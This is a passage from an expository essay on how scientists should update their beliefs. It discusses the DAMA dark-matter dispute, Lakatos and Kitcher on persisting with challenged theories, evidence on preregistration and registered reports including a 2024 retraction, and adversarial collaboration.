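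Two other groups therefore built detectors from the same material as DAMA's. COSINE-100 ran in South Korea from 2016 to 2023, and ANAIS-112 ran in Spain from 2017 to January 2026. Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025) combined about six years of data from each detector in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*. The table gives the size of the yearly cycle in two energy ranges, in events per day per tonne of crystal per thousand electronvolts (keV).

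| Energy range | DAMA/LIBRA | ANAIS and COSINE combined | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 keV | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 4.7 sigma |
| 2–6 keV | 10.2 ± 0.8 | 2.7 ± 2.1 | 3.5 sigma |

If all the detectors were measuring the same cycle, a disagreement of 4.7 sigma would arise by chance about three times in a million, and one of 3.5 sigma about once in 2,000. Both combined results are consistent with no cycle.

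DAMA's defenders can point to a possible difference between the crystals. When dark matter hits an atomic nucleus, the crystal gives off only a fraction of the light that an electron of the same energy would produce. DAMA measured this fraction, called the quenching factor, as 0.30 for sodium, while ANAIS measured 0.21 in its own crystals. The same collision would then look less energetic in ANAIS, and DAMA's range of 2–6 keV would correspond to roughly 1.3–4 keV. ANAIS searched that range and still found no cycle, in conflict with DAMA at 4.2 sigma. But the correction relies on difficult measurements, and Carlin and colleagues acknowledge that the factor might vary between crystals. ANAIS and COSINE bought their crystals from the same manufacturer, so an unknown property they share could affect both experiments.

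The DAMA group has also argued that uncertainty about the galaxy's dark matter and the detectors leaves room for its interpretation. This reply became more important after the group lowered its energy threshold from 2 to 1 keV. The simplest models predicted that the cycle would either grow sharply or shrink below 2 keV, depending on the particle's mass. Instead, it grew smoothly. More complicated models can fit, but they need fine-tuning to agree with all the other experiments, so they were less probable to begin with. The review *Hunting dark matter* (2026) likewise describes the results as very difficult to reconcile with dark matter without significant tuning.

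DAMA has a stronger answer to one criticism of its analysis. The group subtracts the average event rate for each year, which can create a false yearly cycle if the background changes slowly over time. When COSINE analysed its own data in a similar way, it produced a cycle about as large as DAMA's, but with its peak in winter instead of summer. DAMA replied that each of its years began when the dark matter rate should be low, so only a steadily rising background could produce a summer peak. Radioactive backgrounds usually fall, and Martinez and colleagues, who belong to the rival experiments, agree that a rising one is hard to justify. DAMA says it has also checked every other effect that critics have proposed, including radon, temperature and cosmic rays, but it has not released its data for others to check.

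How much the null results should change a DAMA physicist's mind therefore depends mostly on how likely it is that a difference between crystals hid the signal. Suppose the physicist was 80% sure that dark matter caused the DAMA signal, and thought there was a 10% chance that such a difference would hide it from ANAIS and COSINE. Suppose also that those experiments would see nothing if dark matter were not the cause. The likelihood ratio is then about 1/10, however many sigma separate the measurements, and the physicist's confidence should fall to 29%. If the chance of a hidden signal was only 1%, confidence should fall to 4%. A physicist who put that chance at 1% before the experiments and 10% afterwards would need a reason for the change beyond the results themselves.

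It is hard to tell whether attachment explains why DAMA has stood by its claim. The group spent nearly 30 years running these detectors, and withdrawing the interpretation would mean giving up a discovery of historic importance. But its signal is real, and the critics have not found the cause. *Towards a Robust Model-Independent Test of the DAMA/LIBRA Dark Matter Signal* (2025), the ANAIS group's own paper, calls the signal statistically overwhelming. The critics also have a stake in the dispute, since the puzzle helps to justify building more sodium iodide detectors.

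Some of those detectors could close the remaining gaps. COSINUS, now being set up at Gran Sasso, will measure heat as well as light, so it can identify collisions with nuclei and depend less on the quenching factor. SABRE is planned as two detectors, one at Gran Sasso and one in an Australian gold mine. Dark matter should produce a peak in June at both sites, but a cycle caused by local seasons should differ between them. If the Gran Sasso detector records DAMA's cycle and the Australian one doesn't, the cause is probably something in or around the Italian laboratory.

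## When holding on to a challenged claim is reasonable

Even a scientist with no attachment to a theory may keep working on it after results have gone against it. Philosophers of science have long defended this persistence, for three reasons. A failed prediction shows that some assumption behind it was false, but that assumption may not be the theory itself. Changing one of the other assumptions sometimes leads to a discovery. And a scientific community learns more if some members keep working on ideas that most have dropped.

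### Which assumption failed

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions. To predict where a planet will be tonight, an astronomer needs not only Newton's laws but also the positions and masses of the bodies that pull on it. If the planet turns up somewhere else, at least one of these laws or assumptions is false, but the astronomer can't tell from this alone which one. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, including those about mathematics and logic, and argued that a person could keep any claim by changing enough others. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem "holist underdetermination".

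Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to decide whether to keep Newton's laws when a planet did not follow the orbit those laws implied. The first planet was Uranus. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet should be, and in September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predicted one, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unknown body, or a group of them, close to the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a planet cross the Sun's face, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without confirming that it existed. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity and no extra planet.

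Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, so his failure with Mercury does not show that he was unreasonable to try. But Duhem's point does not imply that every assumption is equally doubtful, or that a scientist can protect the theory indefinitely without consequence.

Suppose an astronomer is 99% sure of Newton's laws and, independently, 70% sure that there is no unknown planet near the Sun. Mercury will stay on course if both beliefs are true and go off course otherwise. When it goes off course, Bayes' rule lowers confidence in Newton's laws only to 97%, while the probability of an unknown planet rises from 30% to 98%. Astronomers then run a search that would have a 90% chance of finding such a planet if it existed, and they find nothing. Confidence in Newton's laws should now fall to 80%. The astronomer was right at first to doubt the list of planets rather than the theory, but the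 failed search is a reason to doubt the theory much more. Confidence would fall less if there were other possible explanations, such as a ring of asteroids, that nobody had checked yet.

If an expert says that the conditions for a forecast never held, evidence that they did hold should count against the expert's theory.

### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good repairs to a theory from bad ones. He judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he argues that a new version of a theory must predict something that its predecessor or rival did not, and at least some of these new predictions must come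 true. He calls a programme progressive if its repairs meet this standard and degenerating if they don't.

The Neptune hypothesis passed the test easily. The Vulcan hypothesis also predicted something new, but astronomers never found the planet. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse. Mercury's orbit was harder to count as a success for Einstein, because astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. Lakatos later accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as new if the theory's core was not designed to explain it. By that standard, Einstein gets credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, but a forecaster gets no credit for adjusting a model until it fits last year's miss.

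Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, used Marxism as his example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. After it happened in Russia, they devised an explanation, as they did for their other failures. Hanke's revised forecast did predict something new, a recession in late 2024, but changing the date added little novelty, and that recession did not come either.

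A serious weakness of the test is that it sets no deadline. Copernicus's theory, published in 1543, implied that nearby stars should seem to shift slightly against distant ones over the year as the Earth goes round the Sun. The shift was too small for astronomers to measure until 1838. Lakatos encouraged a paper by Peter Urbach, published in 1974, which argued that the programme of explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with the programme of explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that average scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that this put the environmental programme in the lead.

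Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, and his friend Paul Feyerabend pointed out a dilemma. If scientists must abandon such programmes, some that would have recovered will be lost, but if they may continue indefinitely, the test rules nothing out. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to work on. He thought scientists could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to rescue it, as long as they kept the record of its failures public. This gives individual scientists a condition for persisting, but it does not fully answer Feyerabend, because funders still have to decide whom to pay.

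### What a community gains from variety

Karl Popper, best known for saying that scientists should try to refute their theories, also thought that science needs a limited amount of dogmatism, because a theory that nobody defends has no chance to show its strengths. Feyerabend recommended a "principle of tenacity", which means choosing a promising theory and sticking to it despite considerable difficulties. He wanted other scientists to develop rival theories at the same time.

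Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher argues that even if the evidence made this choice irrational for du Toit, geology was better off because somebody made it.

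A small example shows why. Ten scientists want to solve a problem. Approach A has a 0.6 chance of success if six people work on it, and gains nothing from more. Approach B has a 0.3 chance with four people. If all ten choose A because it is more promising, they succeed with probability 0.6. If six choose A and four choose B, and the outcomes are independent, they fail only when both approaches fail:

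1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72

Kitcher's own calculations assume that the two approaches can't both succeed, and that assumption would raise the figure to 0.9. The gain comes from the four people A did not need. If they could have raised A's chance to 0.75, keeping everyone on A would have been better.

Kitcher suggests that ambition can spread scientists out even if nobody is stubborn. Suppose each successful approach earns a prize, and everyone who worked on it is equally likely to win. With all ten on A, each has a 6% chance of winning, while four who moved to B together would have 7.5% each. But if B is hopeless with fewer than four people, nobody will want to go first. Once four are there, any of them could do better by returning to A, where seven people would share a 60% chance, or 8.6% each. A laboratory director who assigned four people to B would solve both problems, which is one of Kitcher's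 suggestions, and so would four people who stubbornly believed in B.

### Simulations of stubborn groups

Variety also protects a community from being misled by a single result. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in it, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. After his result, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it was right.

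The philosopher Kevin Zollman discussed this case in 2010 alongside a simulation of scientists choosing between two methods. Each simulated scientist uses the method that currently looks better and learns from colleagues' results. If everyone sees every result, an early run of bad luck can make the whole group abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data to correct the mistake. Groups did better when members saw fewer of each other's results or started with strong opinions. But when both were true, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough for people to test the options and then ends.

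Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, added confirmation bias to a similar model. One option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every agent tries its preferred option 1,000 times and shares the results. It always learns from its own results, but accepts a colleague's with probability

λ^*t*

where λ is how probable the agent thought that exact result was, and *t* is the strength of the bias. With a λ of 0.1, an agent accepts the result 56% of the time if *t* is 0.25, and only 17% of the time if *t* is 0.75.

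Groups with more bias agreed on the better option more often, because agents who preferred it did not give up on it after a few bad results. They also took longer to agree. All the unbiased groups reached agreement within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased groups still had not after 30,000. The benefit of waiting was small, since the worse option produces only one fewer success in every thousand attempts. If the difference between the options were large, most groups would find the better one without any bias.

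The benefit depends on the stubborn agents yielding eventually. They share all their data, and every result has some chance of changing a colleague's mind, so the whole group eventually agrees. Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a version in which agents reject any result that seems too improbable. Some groups then split permanently, with one side never learning that its option was worse. Zollman, describing a different model of biased scientists, warns that small changes in a group's social structure can turn its performance from excellent to abysmal. Real scientists may withhold data, or use their influence over journals and grants to keep contrary results from reaching others, and the models don't support stubbornness of that kind.

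Groups can also maintain variety without bias. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino and colleagues, 2024) lists sparse social networks and noisy communication among the mechanisms that do this. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) compares such mechanisms and favours ones that do less harm than stubbornness, such as having funders spread their money across approaches. For example, a funder could pay four people to work on B without anyone having to misjudge the evidence.

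### Working on a claim without believing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as true, or at least as well enough supported to rely on, and pursue it when they spend time developing and testing it. According to Whitt (2023), in *Theory Pursuit*, many nineteenth-century chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research but declined to accept it. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, argues that talk of "theory choice" hides such ambiguities. Two scientists who seem to disagree about whether a theory is true may disagree only about whether it deserves more work.

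The case for persistence justifies continuing to work on a challenged claim much better than it justifies staying as confident in it. In the example with ten scientists, the four who work on B can agree with everyone else that A is twice as likely to succeed. Saying that B is the better bet would add nothing to the benefit of their work, and if they persuaded everyone else, all ten might work on B and the chance of success could fall from 0.72 to 0.3. This distinction is hard to see in the simulations because the agents always work on whatever they believe is best, so only a mistaken belief can keep any of them working on an unpopular option.

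Kitcher doubts that distinguishing between believing a theory and working on it removes the conflict between what is rational for a scientist and what is good for science. A scientist who wants true beliefs seems to have the same reason to work on the better-supported theory as to believe it, since working on a false theory is likely to produce more falsehoods. Choosing the weaker theory makes sense for someone who cares about what the whole community learns and knows that others are working on the stronger one. Kitcher thinks this requires a kind of altruism that traditional accounts of rationality leave out.

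A more practical objection is that people may not work hard on something they don't believe. The moon scientists Mitroff interviewed said that commitment gave them energy, and a half-hearted test of B is worth little. But a scientist can be fully convinced that B is worth five years of work while giving it a 30% chance of being right. Doctors try treatments that will probably fail, and lawyers build strong cases for clients they doubt. The objection is stronger when the chance is 3%. Few people would knowingly spend a decade on an idea that unlikely, so some of science's least likely discoveries may have come from people who overrated their own ideas.

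Even when scientists need optimism to keep working, the benefit comes from the work, so they can still tell a funder what the evidence supports or let a less committed colleague write that part of the application. They are tempted to exaggerate because funders may refuse to support a project with a stated 3% chance of success. Funders who want honest estimates would have to be willing to pay for some projects that are unlikely to succeed.

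The argument applies less to economic forecasters than to scientists. A client who buys a recession forecast wants the probability and may move money because of it. An economist may be right to keep studying the money supply after a failed forecast, but that doesn't justify leaving the published probability at 80% when the evidence supports 33%.

### Signs of reasonable persistence

An observer can start by asking the person how likely the claim is to be true and, separately, whether it deserves more work. Someone can reasonably think the claim is less likely than they did before the bad result and still think it deserves more work. If they defend their probability estimate by pointing to how fruitful the research is, they are probably confusing the two questions. If their estimate has hardly changed, they should be able to say which auxiliary assumption they blame for the result, and how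 likely they thought that assumption was to be wrong before they saw it.

The repair should also be testable. A physicist who blames a property of the crystals for a null result can say which measurement would reveal that property, as Le Verrier could say where to look for a planet. It is fair to ask what result would lower the person's confidence, and by how much, but too much to demand a single result that would make them abandon the whole theory. Lakatos thought that many Newtonians could not have named one. A history of repairs is more informative than any single repair. Someone whose last five explanations each protected the theory and predicted nothing that came true has a degenerating programme, however plausible the sixth sounds.

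How a scientist treats rivals is also revealing, because the argument from variety applies to the rivals' theories as well. Scientists who use the argument should be content for their theory to have a minority of the field's people and money, and should want others to pursue the alternatives. They should release their data, list their theory's failures when they present it, and judge rivals' grant applications by the standard they want for their own. If they say that unpopular ideas deserve a chance but vote against funding competing ones, they are defending their own position, and the argument from variety doesn't justify holding it.

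## Preregistration and judging a test before its result

A psychologist who blames a poor questionnaire for a disappointing result may be right. To judge that excuse, colleagues need to know how good the questionnaire seemed before the result, and the psychologist's memory of this is unreliable. Many scientists therefore write down their plans in advance. A preregistration is a dated, unalterable record of the hypotheses and analysis plan, made before the researchers see the data. A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts based on its question and method, before the results exist.

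### What a preregistration fixes

According to IKG's *New Publication*, a post by a research institute at Bielefeld University, a complete preregistration states the expected pattern of results, the measures, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, and the planned analyses. Fixing the sample size also sets when the researchers will stop collecting data.

Every choice left open makes a positive result less informative. Suppose a researcher is 50% sure that a new teaching method works, and plans one test that would detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the method works, and should raise the researcher's confidence to 94%. If the researcher instead measures five unrelated skills and reports whichever one improved, the chance of a false alarm rises to 23%, so a positive result should raise confidence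 only to about 82%. Checking the data at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first positive result also raises the false-alarm rate, from 5% to 14%.

The researcher may not mean to mislead anyone. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* explains that this kind of flexibility can lead scientists to fool themselves as well as each other. Someone who sees that only reading scores improved can easily come to feel that reading was the obvious thing to measure.

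For a registered report, researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers criticise the method while there is still time to change it. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow it. When journals review finished papers instead, they can favour those with positive results, which gives authors a reason to find such results.

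| What a researcher might do after a disappointing result | With a preregistration | With a registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another hypothesis, measure or analysis | Readers can notice if they compare the plan with the paper | Reviewers already have the plan to compare |
| Collect more data until the result is positive | Readers can notice if the plan gave a sample size | Reviewers already have the agreed sample size |
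| Leave the study unpublished | Still easy, though the plan stays on file | Possible, but it means giving up a promised publication |
| Say that the study was a poor test | Still easy | Awkward, after defending the method to reviewers |

### Committing to an answer, a test or a conclusion

An economist who announces an 80% chance of recession commits to an answer, and then has a position to defend. The economist can also commit to a test by naming the date and the official figures that will settle the question, which doesn't require an opinion about the result. Saying in January how far the forecast will fall if the summer's job figures are strong is a commitment to a conclusion.

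*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* warns that scientists often confuse a prediction with the analysis that tests it. Students, for example, wrongly infer that a result is more robust if they predicted it. The false-alarm rate depends on the analysis, so fixing the analysis plan in advance helps even researchers who have no prediction and only want to know whether men and women differ on some trait. Recording a careful prediction without fixing the analysis doesn't provide this protection, and it gives the researcher a prediction to defend.

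Even when a test is fixed in advance, people can still disagree about what its result means. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. By that definition, scientists who would dismiss a failure have not agreed to a replication, however closely the new study copies the old one. *The best time to argue about what a replication means?* (2020) recommends that the original researchers and the replicators agree on the design and their expectations before the study begins.

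Suppose a psychologist is 80% sure of an effect and says beforehand that a planned study has a 90% chance of finding it if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the study finds nothing, the psychologist's confidence should fall to 30%. But if the psychologist then decides that the questionnaire was poor and the study had only a 50% chance of finding a real effect, confidence falls only to 68%. Tetlock's reputational bets prevented such reassessments by recording experts' likelihood ratios in advance.

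Sometimes the questionnaire really is poor, and nobody knows until participants fill it in. A commitment to a conclusion should therefore allow for exceptions, but the psychologist can list the likely ones beforehand, such as participants failing a check that they understood the questions. If an unforeseen flaw appears, colleagues can ask whether the psychologist would have mentioned it after a positive result.

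### Predictions made before and after a task

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Like the misremembered forecasts of Tetlock's experts, it can prevent updating by hiding people's errors from them. In *GTIDHNIHS* (an anagram of "hindsight"), Hom and Ciaramitaro (2001) found that people who judged anagrams in hindsight thought them easier than people who had worked on them did.

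Hindsight bias is partly reversible. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that people who had given an outcome a high probability in hindsight lowered it when asked to judge as if they didn't know the outcome. People are rarely asked to do this in ordinary life, and a written prediction makes the effort unnecessary.

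Charles Ebersole's doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), tested whether written predictions help people update. In two studies, people solved difficult anagrams. Some predicted their performance before the task, while others reported their predictions only afterwards. In both studies, the predictions made in advance were further from people's actual performance, and the people who made them changed their beliefs about their own verbal ability more.

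Hindsight could produce the difference. Suppose two people each expect to solve 12 of 20 anagrams, and each solves 5. One wrote down the prediction and sees a shortfall of 7. The other did not and, when asked afterwards, recalls expecting about 8 and sees a shortfall of about 3. If people revise their view of their ability in proportion to the shortfall, the person with no written prediction will revise less than half as much.

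Ebersole ran further studies to check this explanation. Recording a prediction increased updating most among people who directly tested their own predictions. The effect seemed to come from the larger gap between prediction and performance, not from people misremembering how they had first rated their verbal ability. Updating was also related to how valid people thought the task was, so some may still have avoided updating by deciding that anagrams are a poor test of verbal ability.

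More updating is not always better. One set of anagrams is limited evidence about verbal ability, so some of the people who revised most may have overreacted. Ebersole's participants also had much less at stake than a scientist with a published theory. Brian Nosek, who supervised the dissertation, is one of the best-known advocates of preregistration, so a replication by a sceptical laboratory would be useful.

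### Rating a study before seeing what it found

In Ebersole's last study, some participants committed themselves to an evaluation of new scientific studies before seeing the results. People normally think better of studies that agree with them, but these participants' evaluations showed no relation to their prior beliefs. They also updated their beliefs more. They had already decided how good the evidence was, so they could no longer rate it lower because they disliked the results.

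*Nudging accurate scientific communication* shows how strongly a result can affect people's judgements of a study. Participants said which of two experiments they preferred. Among those with no view on the hypothesis, a positive result raised an experiment's appeal by 0.37 points, about as much as a large sample did (0.34) and more than random assignment did (0.25). The figure works out at 0.95 for people who most strongly believed the hypothesis and −0.21 for those who most strongly disbelieved it, which means the disbelievers slightly preferred experiments without a positive result.

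Judging a test before seeing its result suits people who have already staked their reputation on a claim, because it does not ask them to make another prediction. A journal could remove the results from a new test of a famous effect, send it to the scientist who discovered the effect, and ask how much weight the study deserves. The scientist could change that assessment later, but would have to explain why to an editor who had the original on file.

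### Why written predictions do not always help

In the pea experiment, writing down a first estimate made people neglect useful information, and Falk and Zimmermann found the same in 2018. Ebersole's participants also wrote something down first, yet they updated more. Part of the difference comes from the comparison groups. Falk and Zimmermann compared people who wrote an estimate with people who wrote none, which measures how much having a position to defend hinders updating. Everyone in Ebersole's first studies made a prediction and only the timing differed, so those studies measured the benefit of predicting before the outcome instead of after it. That benefit could be real even if writing a prediction also hinders updating.

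The two tasks also involved revising different beliefs. To use the hint about the peas, people had to abandon the number they had written. In the anagram task, the outcome had already settled the prediction, and people were revising a separate belief about their ability. A hint is also easier to dismiss than an outcome. People estimating the peas could decide that the earlier group had guessed badly, but Ebersole's participants could hardly deny how many anagrams they had solved.

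For most of the year, a recession forecast is more like the pea estimate, because new figures cast doubt on the published number itself and economists can argue about what they mean. Once the year is over, the forecast is more like the anagram prediction. Writing down a forecast may therefore make an economist slower to revise it while the outcome is open, but better able to learn from the outcome afterwards. An experiment could test this by comparing people who record nothing, people who record a forecast, and people who record only how they would respond to different news.

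### What happens in journals

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, calls the record of ordinary papers "an extraordinary winning streak".

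The share of positive results in ordinary papers is too high to be believable. If studies detect real effects 80% of the time, no more than 80% of results should be positive even if every hypothesis is true. The 44% in registered reports is what one would expect if about half the hypotheses were true. But researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, such as findings others have failed to repeat, which could explain some of the gap. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports have fewer positive results because they reduce selective publication and false alarms.

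Preregistration seems to have less effect without a promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, although more of them included a calculation of the sample size needed. In 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz had found positive results in 64% of preregistered publications and 79% of others, but they counted registered reports, which come with a promise to publish, as preregistered.

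Selective publication could produce this pattern even if every researcher followed their plan. Suppose 100 preregistered studies produce 44 positive results, and journals publish all 44 but only a tenth of the rest. Then 89% of the published results will be positive. The plans for the unpublished studies would still be on file, so a determined reader could count those studies.

A preregistration can also fail because it is too vague or because its authors ignore it. In *The effectiveness of preregistration*, Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues name two conditions for it to work: the plan must be strict, and the published study must follow it. The blog post *It's Ariely time* (2024) describes an experiment whose preregistration was too vague to be useful and whose reported results did not follow it, although the results section read as if everything had gone as planned. The post still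 describes this as a kind of success, because readers could compare the preregistration with the reported results.

Researchers who have tried preregistration mostly like it. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) covered 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered their own work. They generally thought it improved the quality of their projects but took more work. People who dislike preregistration are less likely to have used it, so the survey probably makes preregistration look better than it is.

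### The retraction of a paper on rigour

In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by John Protzko and colleagues, including Nosek, on whether careful methods make findings easier to repeat. Four laboratories had spent six years testing each other's discoveries, using large samples, preregistration and openly shared materials. Across 16 discoveries, the effects in independent replications were on average 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50% in earlier replication projects. The Center for Open Science, which Nosek directs, celebrated the paper in a post titled *The reforms are working*.

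The paper said that all its analyses were preregistered. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer reported in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the analyses of replicability were not. The project had set out to test a "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon could make it weaker in later studies. One of the paper's authors had proposed this hypothesis, which would have required rethinking the laws of nature if true, but the data did not support it. The published article moved most of this result to a supplement and focused on replicability instead.

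The computer scientist Jessica Hullman looked through the project's files and described them in *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec* (2023). She found an analysis plan from 2018 and another from 2019. Neither appeared to cover the paper's main analysis, and the authors had added the code for that analysis about a year after the second plan.

The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. Hullman, a reviewer in the investigation, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The journal's reasons included misstated hypotheses, the missing preregistration, incomplete reporting, and the choice of measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The authors said they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors", according to *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*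 (Hill, 2024).

The success rate depended on the measure. According to Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam psychology magazine, only 71% of the replications succeeded if success meant landing inside the confidence interval of the original laboratory's confirmatory test. Even a perfect repeat of a true effect with the same sample size would land inside a 95% interval only about 83% of the time, so the 71% is less damning than it sounds. The comparison with earlier projects has a bigger problem. The promising effects that researchers pick from pilot studies tend to look larger than they are. The 97% is measured against a confirmatory test run after that selection, so it leaves out much of the shrinkage that earlier projects measured.

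It is unclear whether attachment contributed to these errors. The authors gave up on the predicted decline effect, as an unattached team should, but they then found support for methods that several of them had championed for years. A large team can also lose track of which analyses it planned. The paper passed peer review even though reviewers had asked for more information about the pilots. Hullman suggested that the authors' reputations may have made reviewers less inclined to look for the preregistration, and also acknowledged that the paper received far more scrutiny than most flawed papers do.

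The retraction left open whether preregistration makes findings more replicable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the most recent large benchmark, came out in April 2026 and covered 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers assessed the replication plans in advance, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Only 55% of the claims replicated. This result shows how much room there was for improvement, but not how much preregistration would help.

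### Whether authors change their minds

Registered reports may improve the published record without changing their authors' beliefs, since a scientist can publish a negative result as promised and still believe in the effect. *The preregistration revolution* (2017), by Nosek and colleagues, proposed preregistration as a remedy for hindsight bias. Such a remedy would affect what scientists believe as well as what they publish. In 2026 Hartmut Blank and colleagues reported what they described as the first empirical test of whether preregistration reduces hindsight bias.

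Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a survey of 351 scientists who were presenting posters at conferences. Whether the scientists had preregistered their study had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how expected they said the results seemed afterwards. With a sample of this size, the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

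Unlike Ebersole's experiments, the survey recorded how expected a result seemed only after the scientists knew it, so it could not show whether that impression had changed. Scientists also choose whether to preregister. If they do so more often for predictions they are sure of, preregistered results should seem more expected to them, which could hide a reduction in hindsight bias. Still, the survey is closer to real science than anagrams are, and it gives no sign that preregistration by itself makes researchers feel more surprised.

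A better study would record scientists' beliefs at each stage of their own research. Protzko and Simons designed one in *How do scientists update their beliefs?* (2019) for scientists working on six large replication projects. These scientists estimated the size of the original effect and reported how strongly they believed in it before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and after seeing everyone else's. To isolate the effect of preregistration, researchers would also need a comparison group working without a fixed plan.

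*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (September 2026) defends preregistration on the grounds that a written hypothesis deprives scientists of the chance to ignore the failures of their explanations. That seems right, but a scientist can still admit that the prediction failed and blame the test. Recording beforehand what each result would mean addresses that excuse more directly, and Ebersole's last study is the best evidence here that doing so can change beliefs.

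If a scientist publishes a negative result but refuses to believe it, colleagues can still update on it. To do so properly, they have to notice how the study was done, but preregistration seems to make little impression on them. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, preregistration made no detectable difference to how strongly researchers believed a theory. They were only slightly less likely to consider that someone had searched the data for a positive result when studies were preregistered (34%) than when they were not (38%), although those who did suspect this believed the theory less.

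*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, from October 2026, found that larger samples made studies seem more reliable to both people with doctorates and the general public, but preregistration did not. Among the public, the ratings were about 12 times as likely if preregistration had no effect as if it had one. The ratio was only 2.65 among people with doctorates, so a small effect on them remains possible.

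## Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together, and each side states its predictions in advance. Scientists who preregister a study usually still design it without their opponents, who can then dismiss the result by calling the test unfair. That objection is harder to make when the losing side helped design the test.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed adversarial collaboration because he disliked the usual scientific dispute, in which journals print a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. He thought hardly anyone in these exchanges admitted an error or learned anything from the other side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) quotes his hope from 2003 that working with opponents would bring science closer to being "a cumulative social product". But he did not find that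 opponents often persuaded each other. In a 2022 lecture he said that, to a first approximation, people don't change their minds about anything that matters.

Even if he was right, adversarial collaboration may be worth the trouble, because colleagues with no stake in the dispute can learn from the result when neither opponent does.

### Agreeing on a test

The opponents start by working out what they disagree about. Each side describes the other's view in terms the other accepts, which sometimes reveals that they have been using one word for two different things. They then look for a study whose result they predict differently. Each side writes down its prediction, and both agree on which results should move either of them towards the other's position.

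The opponents also choose a neutral arbiter, whom both sides trust to settle arguments about the design and keep busy collaborators working on the project. Some arbiters also analyse the data. One told Isch and colleagues that she had done so without knowing which experimental condition was which. Before collecting data, the group preregisters the plan and promises to publish whatever the result. The opponents then write a joint paper, in which they can record any remaining disagreement about what the results mean.

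A test that both sides accept may be a weak one. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from the INTREPID collaboration, theories about different things may need extra assumptions before they predict anything about the same experiment. Their supporters then have little confidence in the predictions. If each side gives its own prediction a 60% chance and the opposite result 40%, the likelihood ratio will be only 1.5, whichever side wins, compared with 9 if each side is 90% confident.

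### Two theories of consciousness

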